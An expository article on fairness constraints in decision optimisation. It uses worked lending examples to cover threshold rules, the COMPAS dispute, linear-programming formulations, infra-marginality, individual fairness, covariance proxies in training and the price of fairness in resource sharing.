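# Fairness as a constraint in optimisation: what it costs, and when it hurts the groups it is meant to protect

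## Decisions as optimisation problems, and where fairness enters

A fairness constraint is a condition that a rule for making decisions about people has to meet, most often that some rate be equal across groups such as races or sexes. A bank might have to approve the same share of Black and white applicants, or a hospital to screen the same share of healthy men and healthy women for a disease. The idea is part of algorithmic fairness, a field that developed as banks, courts and hospitals began to rely on statistical predictions. The usual method is to choose, from the rules that meet the condition, the one that does the most good by some measure. Excluding some rules cannot improve the best one available, so the condition usually reduces the good achieved by that measure. More surprisingly, the loss sometimes falls on the group the condition was meant to protect.

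### A bank and two hundred applicants

A small invented case carries most of the ideas. A bank has 200 loan applications, 100 from members of group A and 100 from members of group B. It knows certain features of each applicant, such as income, debts and credit history, and from these it estimates the applicant's success probability, here the chance of repaying. (Where the outcome is a bad one, such as a disease or a new crime, writers call the same quantity risk.) Suppose the estimates are right, and that applicants come in only three kinds:

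| Chance of repaying | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B | Bank's average gain per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65 | 35 | +$100 |
| 50% | 20 | 30 | −$50 |
| 20% | 15 | 35 | −$200 |

The bank earns $200 if a borrower repays a loan, loses $300 if the borrower defaults, and earns nothing if it refuses the loan. The last column uses these amounts to give the average profit from lending to each applicant. Lending to an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying earns 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 300 = $100 on average, while lending to one with a 50% chance loses $50.

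The bank needs a decision rule, a function d(x) that gives the probability, between 0 and 1, that a person with features x gets the loan. (A value such as 0.4 means that the bank draws lots.) If p is the chance of repaying, a loan brings in 200p − 300(1 − p) on average, which is positive exactly when p is above 300/500, or 0.6. Since a decision about one applicant doesn't limit what the bank can do with another, it maximises its expected total by lending to everyone above 0.6 and to nobody below. This is called a threshold rule, and here the cut-off is the same for both groups. Group membership may help the bank to estimate p, but once the bank has p, membership doesn't affect the decision. Under this rule, the bank approves 65 people in group A and 35 in group B and expects to make $10,000.

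Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give the general version, with a benefit for each kind of right decision and a cost for each kind of wrong one. Write b₁ and b₀ for the benefits of a correct yes and a correct no, and c₁ and c₀ for the costs of a wrong yes and a wrong no. Yes is then the better answer whenever

p ≥ (b₀ + c₁) / (b₀ + b₁ + c₀ + c₁).

For the bank, b₁ = 200, c₁ = 300 and the other values are zero, which again gives 0.6. If the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detaining someone before trial, the same formula puts the cut-off for detention at a 50% risk. In the expanded version of that work, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) add a medical example. They calculate that if the benefit of treating diabetes early is 50 times the cost of a blood test, doctors should test everyone whose risk is at least 2%.

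The argument assumes that the stakes are the same for everybody, the probabilities are accurate, and the decision maker is neutral about risk. It also assumes that there is enough money for every loan worth making and that decisions about one person don't affect others. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge these assumptions. If detention did more social harm to one group than to another, for example, cost-benefit analysis alone might justify different cut-offs. And if a lender didn't have enough capital for all its good applicants, policymakers might choose to prioritise some groups.

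### Rates that somebody might want equal

The base rate of a group is the share of its members for whom the outcome occurs. In group A, 65 of 100 applicants would repay (52 from the top row of the table, 10 from the middle, 3 from the bottom). In group B, 50 would. Everything that follows results from that gap and from the groups' different distributions of repayment probabilities.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of the decision itself across groups. The bank's rule fails it, approving 65 of every 100 applicants in group A and 35 of every 100 in group B. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equal opportunity, which requires equal rates only among people for whom the outcome occurs, in this case repayment. The rule fails this as well, since it approves 52 of the 65 people who would repay in group A (80%) and 28 of the 50 in group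 B (56%). Equal false positive rates requires the same among those who would not repay, and here the bank lends to 13 of 35 in group A (37%) and 7 of 50 in group B (14%). A false positive in a courtroom clearly burdens the harmless person who is jailed, but in lending it is a loan that goes bad, and it is less clear whether getting that loan benefits the borrower.

Calibration is a property of the estimates, not of the decisions. It means that among people given the same estimate, the outcome occurs equally often in every group. Among applicants to whom the bank assigns a 50% chance of repaying, 10 of 20 in group A and 15 of 30 in group B repay, as calibration requires. Predictive parity is a related criterion that compares repayment rates among approved applicants. Here, 80% of them repay in both groups (52 of 65 in group A and 28 of 35 in group B).

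Hardt and colleagues make two objections to demographic parity. First, a bank could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Second, a bank that knew for certain who would repay would approve 65% of group A and 50% of group B. Demographic parity would forbid these decisions even though they are all correct, whereas equal opportunity always permits a perfect predictor.

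Nor can anyone simply ask for all of them at once. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a calibrated score can have equal averages across groups, both among the people for whom the outcome occurs and among those for whom it does not, only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Near misses do not escape either: a score that comes close to meeting all the conditions can exist only where prediction is close to perfect or base rates are close to equal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a related result for yes-or-no classifications with one line of algebra. If π is the base rate, V the share of approved people for whom the outcome occurs, and T the true positive rate, then

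false positive rate = π/(1 − π) × (1 − V)/V × T.

If V is equal across groups but π differs, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate. In the bank example, V is 0.8 in both groups, so the middle term is 1/4. The false positive rate is 65/35 × 1/4 × 0.80 = 0.37 in group A and 1 × 1/4 × 0.56 = 0.14 in group B.

### The COMPAS dispute

These results came out of a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Many American courts consulted it. In May 2016 ProPublica's *Machine Bias* alleged that it was biased against Black defendants. The journalists had obtained scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had new charges within two years. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 805 of the 1,795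 Black defendants who did not reoffend (45%) had a medium or high score, compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend (23%). Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants had low scores.

Northpointe, the company behind the tool, rejected the analysis. It argued, in effect, that the scores were calibrated, so a score meant the same thing whoever received it. An academic rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown racial bias.

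In October 2016, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues analysed the same data for the *Washington Post* in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, and found that both sides had their facts right. Among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended, as Northpointe maintained. But 52% of Black defendants reoffended overall, against 39% of white defendants, and together those two facts made the disparity that ProPublica had found unavoidable. The researchers did not think this settled the matter in Northpointe's favour. Reoffending was measured by new arrests, which heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods may inflate. Courts could also change how they respond to a high score, for instance by replacing money bail with electronic monitoring.

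If no score can satisfy everyone, somebody has to choose a condition, and it becomes natural to ask how well a rule can do while meeting it. Hardt and colleagues, writing in the same month, already posed the problem as minimising expected loss subject to a fairness condition. The next year the four *Post* writers and one new colleague made the format explicit. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, recast the COMPAS argument as constrained optimisation, in which a policymaker chooses d to maximise

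E[Y·d(X)] − c·E[d(X)]

subject to a parity condition. E stands for the average over all defendants, Y is 1 for those who would commit a violent crime if released and 0 for the rest, and c is the cost of detaining one person, in units of crime prevented. Without a condition the best rule detains everyone whose risk is at least c, whatever their race; with one, the cut-offs generally come apart by group. The bank's problem has the same form with c = 0.6, since its average gain on a loan is $500 × (p − 0.6).

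### Accuracy, utility and welfare

In "the rule that does the most good", "good" can mean the accuracy of the decisions, the utility of whoever makes them, or the welfare of the people they affect. People who write about these problems often switch between these meanings without saying so.

If the bank also lent to the 30 members of group B who have an even chance of repaying, it would approve 65 people in each group and satisfy demographic parity. Accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out right, would not change, because 15 of the 30 would repay and 15 would default, so the bank is right about half of them whether it lends or refuses. The bank's utility, which here is just profit, would fall by $1,500. The effect on the borrowers depends on how much a default harms them. If a repaid loan is worth $300 to the borrower and a default costs them $200, each of the 30 gains $50 on average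 from getting the loan. If a default instead costs them $600, through lost savings and a ruined credit record, each loses $150 on average, so the bank's refusal was protecting them.

In medical testing, the patient bears both the nuisance of a blood test and the harm of an undetected disease, so the best cut-off for patients is close to the one a sensible clinic would choose anyway. Lending is different because a bank's best cut-off may not be society's, as Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge in a footnote. They add that once someone has settled how to weigh the two interests, a threshold rule is still the best way to make the decisions. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) treats the lender's profit and the borrowers' welfare as separate goals.

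Maximising accuracy builds in a theory of welfare, even though it looks neutral. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that it is equivalent to maximising total welfare if everyone benefits equally from a correct prediction and everyone counts the same. They imagine a school that uses a model to choose pupils for extra help before a final exam. The model may identify the pupils who would pass only with help, without accounting for how much passing would matter to each of them. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) drops the assumption of equal benefit. It uses an auction to find out how much each user values an accurate prediction, then trains the model to maximise the total of those values.

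Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, complain that most methods in the field optimise the vendor's utility and so give little idea of how individuals and groups fare. They prove that for any classification a learning algorithm produces, there is a set of weights on people's welfare that would lead a social planner to choose the same one. The proof would work for almost any allocation, so it does little to endorse the classification. The result is useful as a diagnostic, because once the weights are explicit, people can ask whether anyone would defend them.

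Economists call a policy Pareto dominated when another feasible policy is at least as good on every measure, or for every party, being considered, and better for at least one. If we count only the bank's profit and the borrowers' welfare, and a borrower loses $600 by defaulting, then lending to the extra 30 is dominated, because the original rule does better on both measures. It is not dominated if the loss is $200, because the borrowers then gain while the bank loses. Anyone who thinks equal approval rates are good in themselves will count them as a third measure, and since the new rule does better on that measure, the original rule would not dominate it at either loss. Much of the disagreement about fairness constraints is about which measures to count.

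Any such condition therefore raises the questions of how large the loss is and who bears it. If this bank equalises approval rates by lending to the 30, it gives up $1,500 of its $10,000. Whether the borrowers also lose depends on how a default would affect them.

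## Writing fairness as a linear constraint, and the rule that results

A bank with three kinds of applicant can find its best fair rule by trying the alternatives, but with thousands of kinds there are too many to try. For the most common fairness conditions, it can instead use linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to limits on weighted sums of those same unknowns. This works because a group's approval rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are each weighted sums of the bank's decisions.

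### Rates as weighted sums

Consider a second bank, with 100 applicants in each group and only two kinds of applicant, strong and weak. A repaid loan is worth 1 and a default costs 2, to the bank and to the borrower alike. (The unit could be a thousand dollars.)

| Kind | Chance of repaying | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B | Average gain per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 60 | 30 | +0.7 |
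| Weak | 50% | 40 | 70 | −0.5 |

A loan to someone with chance p of repaying gains the bank and the borrower p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 each on average, so it is worth making when p is above two-thirds. Because their payoffs are the same, the total that a group's members gain by borrowing equals the bank's profit from that group. With no fairness condition, the bank lends to every strong applicant and to no weak one. Group A gains 42 and group B gains 21, for a total of 63.

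Now treat the decisions as unknowns. Let a₁ and a₂ be the probabilities that a strong and a weak applicant in group A get a loan, and b₁ and b₂ the same for group B. The bank wants to maximise

42a₁ − 20a₂ + 21b₁ − 35b₂

with each unknown between 0 and 1. Demographic parity adds one equation:

0.6a₁ + 0.4a₂ = 0.3b₁ + 0.7b₂.

For equal opportunity, the bank has to count the people who would repay. There are 74 of them in group A (54 strong and 20 weak) and 62 in group B (27 strong and 35 weak), so the equation is

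(54a₁ + 20a₂)/74 = (27b₁ + 35b₂)/62.

Dividing by 74 and 62 keeps the constraint linear, because these numbers depend only on the applicants and not on the decision rule. Requiring equal false positive rates gives an equation of the same form, using the 26 people in group A and the 38 in group B who would default.

In general, if p(x) is the success probability of someone with features x, the rates for a group g are

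approval rate = E[d(X) | g]

true positive rate = E[p(X)·d(X) | g] / base rate

false positive rate = E[(1 − p(X))·d(X) | g] / (1 − base rate).

d appears once in each of them, multiplied by a fixed quantity. If a regulator allows a slack of five percentage points, the equation becomes two inequalities (neither group's rate may exceed the other's by more than 0.05), and these are linear too. In *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018) sort eleven conditions from the literature this way and find that seven are linear. One of the seven is conditional parity, which requires equal rates only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as their number of past convictions.

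Because d can take values between 0 and 1, a rule can decide some cases by lottery. If every decision had to be yes or no, the average of two permitted rules would often not be a rule at all. With lotteries, the average of two rules that satisfy demographic parity also satisfies it. A set with this property is called convex, and convexity is much of the reason computers can solve very large problems of this kind.

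### A charge on the gap

The standard way to solve such a problem is to charge for the gap between the groups instead of forbidding it. Suppose group A has the higher rate. Let the bank maximise

total − λ × (rate in A − rate in B),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the charge per unit of gap. Each loan that widens the gap now carries a fee, and each loan that narrows it earns a subsidy. Nothing ties one applicant to another any more, so the bank can consider them one at a time and lend wherever the gain is positive after the fee or subsidy.

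If λ is too low the gap stays open, and if it is too high the gap can reverse. Suppose that at some value in between, the bank's best rule has no gap. Any other rule without a gap would also incur no charge, so the bank would have chosen it if its total were higher. The bank's rule is therefore the best of those that meet the condition. The strong duality theorem of linear programming, on which Celis and colleagues build their proof, guarantees that a suitable λ exists. They also show that finding λ is a convex problem that a computer can solve efficiently.

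The multiplier is also the condition's shadow price, the rate at which the best total rises as the regulator loosens the condition.

To state the result for any decision of this type, measure the total as E[d(X)·(p(X) − c)], where c is the cut-off that the decision maker would use without a fairness condition. Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, write the best rule as

accept if p > c + λν,

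where ν is a correction that depends on the condition and on the person's group. If A is the group with the higher rate, the corrections are:

| Condition | ν for a member of group A | ν for a member of group B |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 1 ÷ (share of all applicants who are in A) | −1 ÷ (share who are in B) |
| Equal opportunity | p ÷ (share who are in A and would repay) | −p ÷ (share who are in B and would repay) |
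| Equal false positive rates | (1 − p) ÷ (share who are in A and would default) | −(1 − p) ÷ (share who are in B and would default) |

The correction measures how far one more loan to this applicant would move the gap. It is larger in a small group, where a single loan moves the group's rate further. Under equal opportunity, only loans to people who repay count, and an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying adds 0.8 of such a loan on average, so the correction includes p. The result is still a threshold rule, even though p is on both sides of the inequality. If m is the share in the table, solving for p gives a cut-off of c/(1 − λ/m) in group A and c/(1 + λ/m) in group B.

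Yang and colleagues prove that under all three conditions the cut-off never falls for the group that had the higher rate and never rises for the other. Such a rule requires each person's group membership, which the law forbids using in some fields. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lending decisions that depend explicitly on race or sex. A group-blind rule can apply the correction only through features correlated with group membership, and its effects on each group are harder to predict.

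### The second bank under each condition

To satisfy demographic parity, the second bank makes 60 loans in each group. In group A these go to the strong applicants. In group B they go to the 30 strong applicants and 30 of the 70 weak ones, picked by lot. Group A still gains 42, group B's gain drops from 21 to 6, and the total is 48. The bank could instead have cut group A to 30 loans, but the total would then be only 42. Beyond 30 loans in each group, every extra pair of loans adds a strong applicant in A (+0.7) and a weak one in B (−0.5), so the total rises by 0.2 per pair until A has no strong applicants left.

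If the regulator allowed a gap of one percentage point, the bank would make 59 loans in group B instead of 60 and save 0.5. The shadow price is therefore 0.5 per point until the allowed gap reaches 30 points, when the condition no longer binds. In the formula, this price raises the cut-off from 0.67 to 0.83 in group A and lowers it to 0.50 in group B. The higher cut-off excludes no one in A, because nobody there has a chance of repaying between 0.67 and 0.83. The weak applicants in B are exactly at their group's cut-off, so a lottery decides which of them get loans.

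Equal opportunity gives a quite different result. Without a condition, the bank lends to 73% of those who would repay in group A (54 of 74) and 44% in group B (27 of 62). Lowering A's rate by one point means refusing strong applicants and costs about 0.58. Raising B's rate by one point means accepting weak applicants and costs 0.62. Lowering A's rate is cheaper, so the bank cuts its loans in group A from 60 to about 36. Group A's gain falls to about 25, group B still gains 21, and the total is about 46. If the bank had instead raised B's rate to match A's, it would have made 36 or 37 extra loans in group B and ended with a total of about 45. The bank therefore chooses between two policies that treat applicants very differently on the basis of little more than one unit.

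| Condition | Loans in A | Loans in B | Gain of A | Gain of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 42 | 21 | 63 |
| Demographic parity | 60 | 60 | 42 | 6 | 48 |
| Equal opportunity | 36 | 30 | 25 | 21 | 46 |
| Equal false positive rates | 60 | 42 | 42 | 15 | 57 |

Group B, presumably the one to be protected, is not better off under any of these conditions. This result depends on the numbers, especially the assumption that a default hurts the borrower as much as the bank.

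The example is also unusual in that each condition changes the decisions in only one group. This happens because there are just two kinds of applicant. If the chances of repaying were spread smoothly, some people in group A would be just above the old cut-off and some in group B just below it. Refusing those in group A or accepting those in group B would cost the bank almost nothing, so it would start with them, and both thresholds would move, changing who got loans in each group.

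### Why the best rule is a set of cut-offs

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues gave a more direct argument for thresholds, without any multiplier, in their 2017 paper on the cost of fairness. They assumed that success probabilities are spread smoothly, with no clumps of people at exactly the same value. They then proved that the best rule under demographic parity, or under equal false positive rates, is a separate cut-off for each group, and that no other rule does as well. Under conditional parity, the best rule is a separate cut-off for each group at each level of the legitimate factor. Hardt and colleagues had hinted at the result for false positive rates but had not proved it.

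The proof is an exchange argument, which takes one step for demographic parity. If a rule refuses someone and accepts a less promising member of the same group, swapping the two raises the total without changing the group's approval rate.

A swap does change the false positive rate, so the argument needs a second step when that rate is constrained. Suppose the second bank lends to 50 of the 60 strong applicants in group A and to ten weak ones. Ten borrowers default, five strong and five weak. If the bank replaces the ten weak borrowers with the ten strong applicants it had left out, defaults drop to six. It can then lend to eight more weak applicants, four of whom default, which brings it back to the old false positive rate. It now makes 68 loans instead of 60 with the same ten defaults, so eight more people repay. The same two steps improve any rule that passes over a stronger applicant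 for a weaker one in the same group.

These moves don't change the group's rate, so the result also holds for conditions that allow some slack. It also holds for a decision maker with a fixed quota, such as a court that will detain 30% of defendants, because each quota corresponds to some value of c.

Corbett-Davies and his colleagues concluded from the theorem that if equalising rates requires different cut-offs, it conflicts with holding every individual to the same standard. At the second bank, demographic parity gives a weak applicant in group B a 43% chance of a loan, while a weak applicant in group A who is equally likely to repay has no chance.

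### Infra-marginality

A single cut-off produces equal rates across groups only by coincidence. Using the Broward County data from the COMPAS dispute, the same researchers estimated each defendant's risk of violent reoffending and applied the single cut-off that would detain 30% of defendants. It would detain 39% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 31% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. A larger share of Black defendants had high estimated risks, partly because they were more likely to have prior arrests.

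Economists call this problem infra-marginality. The marginal applicant is the one at the cut-off, and how the decision maker treats that person shows what standard they apply. An approval rate or an error rate depends instead on everyone beyond the cut-off, so it reflects how many such people a group has and how far they are from the cut-off.

Equal base rates would not solve this. Imagine two groups in which 70% of applicants repay. In the first, every applicant has a 70% chance of repaying. In the second, half have a 90% chance and half a 50% chance. With its cut-off at two-thirds, the bank approves all of the first group and half of the second. If defaults became more expensive and the cut-off rose to 80%, the bank would approve none of the first group and still half of the second. The averages are the same throughout, so which group looks favoured depends on how applicants' chances are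 spread around the average and where the cut-off falls. In a simulation by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, two populations had the same average risk, but the one with more people at the high-risk end had higher rates of detention and of false positives.

The idea comes from research on human decision makers, where economists often define discrimination as applying different thresholds to different groups. Researchers cannot observe an official's threshold, so they have to infer it from rates, and infra-marginality can mislead them. An algorithm's threshold can be read directly, so Corbett-Davies and colleagues found it odd that so many fairness measures for algorithms still rely on these averages.

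This argument is good as long as nobody has manipulated the probabilities, and the same paper describes how someone could. Suppose 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and a court detains anyone whose estimated risk is above 30%. An official who wants to release every white defendant uses Black defendants' records to sort them into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives each of them a risk of 20%. The scores are calibrated and both groups face the same threshold, yet the court detains only Black defendants. Lenders once did something similar when they judged applicants by neighbourhood alone and so turned down creditworthy people in poor areas. A common threshold is evidence of equal treatment only if somebody has also checked which information went into the estimates.

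### Conditions that are ratios

Predictive parity, which compares repayment rates among approved applicants, is not linear. A group's rate is E[p(X)·d(X) | g] divided by E[d(X) | g], so the decisions also appear in the denominator. The second bank happens to meet this condition at no cost, because 90% of borrowers in each group repay, but in general the set of rules satisfying it is not convex.

Fixing a target v for the repayment rate makes the condition linear, since it becomes E[(p(X) − v)·d(X) | g] = 0 in each group. One can then solve the problem for many values of v and keep the best answer. Celis and colleagues turn this into an algorithm with a guarantee. If the lowest group's rate must be at least 80% of the highest's, with a tolerance of one percentage point, the algorithm solves at most 80 linear problems. Each further condition of this sort multiplies that number.

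*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, 2022) shows that the best rule under predictive parity still uses a cut-off for each group, but that in one group the cut-off may be an upper limit, so that the decision maker picks the least promising people. For example, suppose 1,000 applicants in one group all have a 70% chance of repaying, while the other group has 50 applicants at 90% and 50 at 70%. At the second bank's stakes, all 1,100 loans are worth making. But borrowers in the large group will repay at a rate of 70% whichever applicants the bank picks, so predictive parity requires borrowers in the small group to repay at 70% as well. The bank must therefore turn away the 50 best applicants, unless it stops lending to the large group altogether, which would cost it far more.

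The multiplier λ explains the reversal. Under demographic parity, the penalty is the same for everyone in a group, so the lender still prefers the members most likely to repay. Under predictive parity, the penalty grows with p − v, and if λ is large enough, it grows faster than the gain from lending. Baumann also considers sufficiency, which further requires that refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate in every group. Under sufficiency, even group-specific cut-offs are not enough, and the best rule treats people unfairly within every group but one.

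### Comparing individuals instead of groups

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, begin with pairs of people. Their principle is that those who are similar for the purpose at hand should have similar chances. They assume a metric, a number D(x, y) between 0 and 1 that expresses how different two people are with respect to the task, and imagine that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it. For yes-or-no decisions the condition is

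|d(x) − d(y)| ≤ D(x, y) for every pair x and y.

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It amounts to two linear inequalities for each pair of applicants, or 39,800 for 200 applicants, so the best rule is again the solution of a linear programme. At least one rule always qualifies, because giving everybody the same chance satisfies every inequality.

Suppose the regulator defines the distance between two applicants as the difference in their chances of repaying. Strong and weak applicants are then 0.4 apart, so their chances of a loan may differ by at most 40 percentage points. The second bank does best by lending to every strong applicant and giving each weak one a 60% chance of a loan. Its total drops to 30, well below what it gets under any of the group conditions. Approval rates are 84% in group A and 72% in group B. If the regulator instead treated strong and weak applicants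 as entirely different, with a distance of 1, the bank could return to its original rule and its total of 63.

Almost everything therefore depends on the metric, and Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying one is among the most challenging parts of their proposal. They also prove that, for distances of at most 1, the largest gap between groups their condition allows is the earthmover distance, the smallest amount of movement that would turn one group's distribution into the other's. Group B would look like group A if 30% of its members moved from weak to strong, a distance of 0.4. The earthmover distance is therefore 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, exactly the gap between 84% and 72%.

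When the groups differ a lot, this kind of fairness and demographic parity are hard to combine. If the second bank had to satisfy both, with the distance at 0.4, it would have to give all its applicants the same chance of a loan. Its best choice would be to lend to all 200, for a total of 8. Dwork and colleagues describe the same problem and suggest keeping parity and the comparisons within each group while relaxing the comparisons between groups.

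They protected comparisons within a group because a hostile firm could otherwise meet a parity requirement by deliberately choosing unqualified members of a minority, then cite their failures to justify later discrimination. A firm maximising an honest estimate of its gains would never do this, by the exchange argument, but the parity equation alone does not stop a firm with other aims.

### Training a model with a stand-in

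So far the unknowns have been the decisions themselves. In practice a bank often trains a model that turns an applicant's features into a score, such as a weighted sum θ·x, and lends if the score is above zero. The unknowns are then the weights θ, and the approval rate is no longer linear in them. The rate stays constant as the weights change until somebody's score crosses zero, and then it jumps. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fairness Constraints* that this makes the exact condition hard to impose during training, because the condition is not convex and, where the rate is flat, an algorithm can't tell which way to adjust the weights.

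Some conditions are not convex even if the model can be any function. A lender might want the whole distribution of scores to be the same in both groups, so that approval rates would be equal at every possible cut-off. De Lara, Deronzier and colleagues (2024), in *On the nonconvexity of some push-forward constraints*, show that this condition is usually non-convex. Their simplest example has four people, with Ann and Ben in one group and Cal and Dee in the other (names added). One model gives high scores to Ann and Cal and low scores to Ben and Dee. Another gives high scores to Ann and Dee and low scores to Ben and Cal. Under both models, each group has one high score and one low score. Averaging the two models leaves Ann's high score and Ben's low score unchanged but gives Cal and Dee both a middle score, so the distributions no longer match.

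Therefore, no convex penalty can be zero for exactly the models that meet the condition. De Lara and colleagues took up the subject after failing to find such a penalty. Demographic parity of decisions avoids this problem when decisions can be randomised, because it depends only on each group's average decision, and averaging two rules averages their rates.

Zafar and colleagues replace the exact condition with one that is easier to handle. They limit the covariance between group membership and the score,

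−k ≤ (1/N) Σ (z − z̄)·θ·x ≤ k,

where z is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other, z̄ is its average, the sum runs over N past applicants, and k sets how strict the limit is. For a score of this kind the condition is linear in θ, so training remains a convex problem. The problem can also be turned around, to make the covariance as small as possible while capping the loss of accuracy. That would suit an employer whose legal duty is to cause the least disparity compatible with the needs of the business.

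In one test on artificial data, Zafar and colleagues' unconstrained model was 87% accurate and accepted 33% of one group and 74% of the other. Tightening the fairness constraint moved the acceptance rates to 50% and 51% and lowered accuracy to 74%. The features came from bell-shaped distributions, which probably suits the method.

The limit compares the groups' average scores. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) derives an equivalent condition by another route and notes that the cut-off drops out of it. This omission is serious because approval depends on which side of the cut-off a score falls. Suppose everyone in one group scores 1, while in the other group 20 people score 9 and 80 score −1. Both averages are 1, so the covariance is zero, but the bank approves everyone in the first group and a fifth of the second.

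Zafar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that zero covariance does not guarantee parity. They also say that parity brings the covariance close to zero, which isn't true in general. If half of each group scores −1 and the other half scores 1 in one group and 3 in the other, approval rates are equal but average scores differ, so the covariance isn't zero. The covariance constraint can therefore reject fair models as well as admit unfair ones, and anyone who uses it has to check the actual approval rates afterwards.

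The stand-in is even weaker for error rates. Zafar and colleagues measure the covariance only over misclassified people, and the resulting condition is a difference of two convex functions. Standard heuristics often find a good solution to such problems but do not guarantee the best one. Zafar and colleagues had no efficient method for conditions on rates among approved or refused applicants, which are again ratio conditions, and left them to later work.

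The constraint is also sensitive to the scale of the weights. Dividing every weight by 100 divides the covariance by 100 without changing any decision, so a model can meet the limit partly by shrinking all its scores towards zero. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) gives a case where the best model under approximations of this kind was close to the one with every weight at zero, which is perfectly fair but uninformative. A tighter convex approximation gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy.

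But a model trained to meet the exact condition on past data can violate parity on new applicants. In the experiments in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, imposing the condition tended to produce models that gave many people scores very near zero, so slight changes in the data pushed some of them across the cut-off.

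## How the cost of fairness is defined and bounded

Demographic parity lowers the second bank's total from 63 to 48, a loss of 24%. Operations researchers call this percentage the price of fairness. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) coined the term in *The Price of Fairness* for a different type of problem, with air traffic as their main example. When bad weather reduces the number of take-off and landing slots, the US Federal Aviation Administration has to divide the remaining slots among airlines. Researchers had designed schedules that would greatly reduce the total cost of delays, but most were never used, apparently because they would have left some airlines worse off.

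### Sharing a resource

Suppose a decision maker divides something scarce among n parties, and each division gives every party some utility. Then

price of fairness = (largest possible total − total under the fair division) / largest possible total.

Bertsimas and his colleagues studied two ideas of a fair division. Max-min fairness makes the worst-off party as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. Under proportional fairness, a transfer is justified if the gainer's utility rises by a larger percentage than the loser's falls. The proportionally fair division is the one that no such transfer can improve, and it maximises the product of the utilities.

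They assumed that every party would get the same utility, say 1, if its interests alone counted, and that the set of achievable utilities is convex. The price is then at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n under proportional fairness

1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under max-min fairness.

| Parties | Proportional fairness | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 44.4% |
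| 100 | 81% | 96% |

For two parties, max-min fairness loses at most one ninth of the largest possible total. In the worst case, the division with the largest total gives the first party its maximum utility of 1 and the second party v. The decision maker could instead favour the second party completely, for utilities of 0 and 1. By convexity, any mixture of these two divisions is also possible, and one mixture gives both parties 1/(2 − v). Max-min fairness therefore achieves a total of at least 2/(2 − v), compared with 1 + v for the first division. The ratio of these totals is lowest when v is one half, where it is 8/9.

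When two laboratories share a machine for an hour, max-min fairness can reduce their total utility by one-ninth. The first laboratory needs 30 minutes to finish its work and the second needs the full hour, and each one's utility is the fraction of its work that it finishes. Total utility is largest when each gets 30 minutes (1 + ½ = 1.5). Max-min fairness gives the first laboratory 20 minutes and the second 40, so each finishes two-thirds of its work and total utility is 1.33.

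Proportional fairness doesn't reduce the total here. Moving a minute from the first laboratory to the second would lower the first's output by 3.3% and raise the second's by the same percentage, so the transfer isn't justified. If the first laboratory needed 44 minutes, proportional fairness would still split the hour equally, but the total would be 1.18 instead of 1.27. This loss of 6.7% is the largest possible for two parties. In the worst case, proportional fairness gives one party half of its maximum and the other some share a of its own, while the largest possible total is 2 − 1/(2a). The loss is greatest when a is about 0.68, as in this example. The 8.6% in the table is therefore a valid upper bound, but no two-party case reaches it. Bertsimas and colleagues proved that their formula for proportional fairness is exact when √n is a whole number, as it is for four parties.

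The loss arises because some parties need more of the resource than others to gain the same utility. In an example from the 2011 paper, a communication network has three links in a row, each able to carry one unit of traffic. Three users need one link each, and two others need all three. If the network serves only the one-link users, it carries three units in total. Max-min fairness gives each of the five users a third of a unit, for a total of 1.67, which is 44% less. A larger network can have longer routes and more users who need them, so the worst-case loss grows with n.

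Both assumptions matter. If a resource is worth 10 to one party and 1 to another, giving each of them half produces a total of 5.5 instead of 10, a loss of 45%. If the only alternative to giving everything to one party (utility 1) is a split that leaves each with 0.01, the set of achievable utilities isn't convex and max-min fairness loses 98%. Tossing a coin for the whole resource would make the set convex. Each party's expected utility would then be 0.5, and the expected total would stay at 1.

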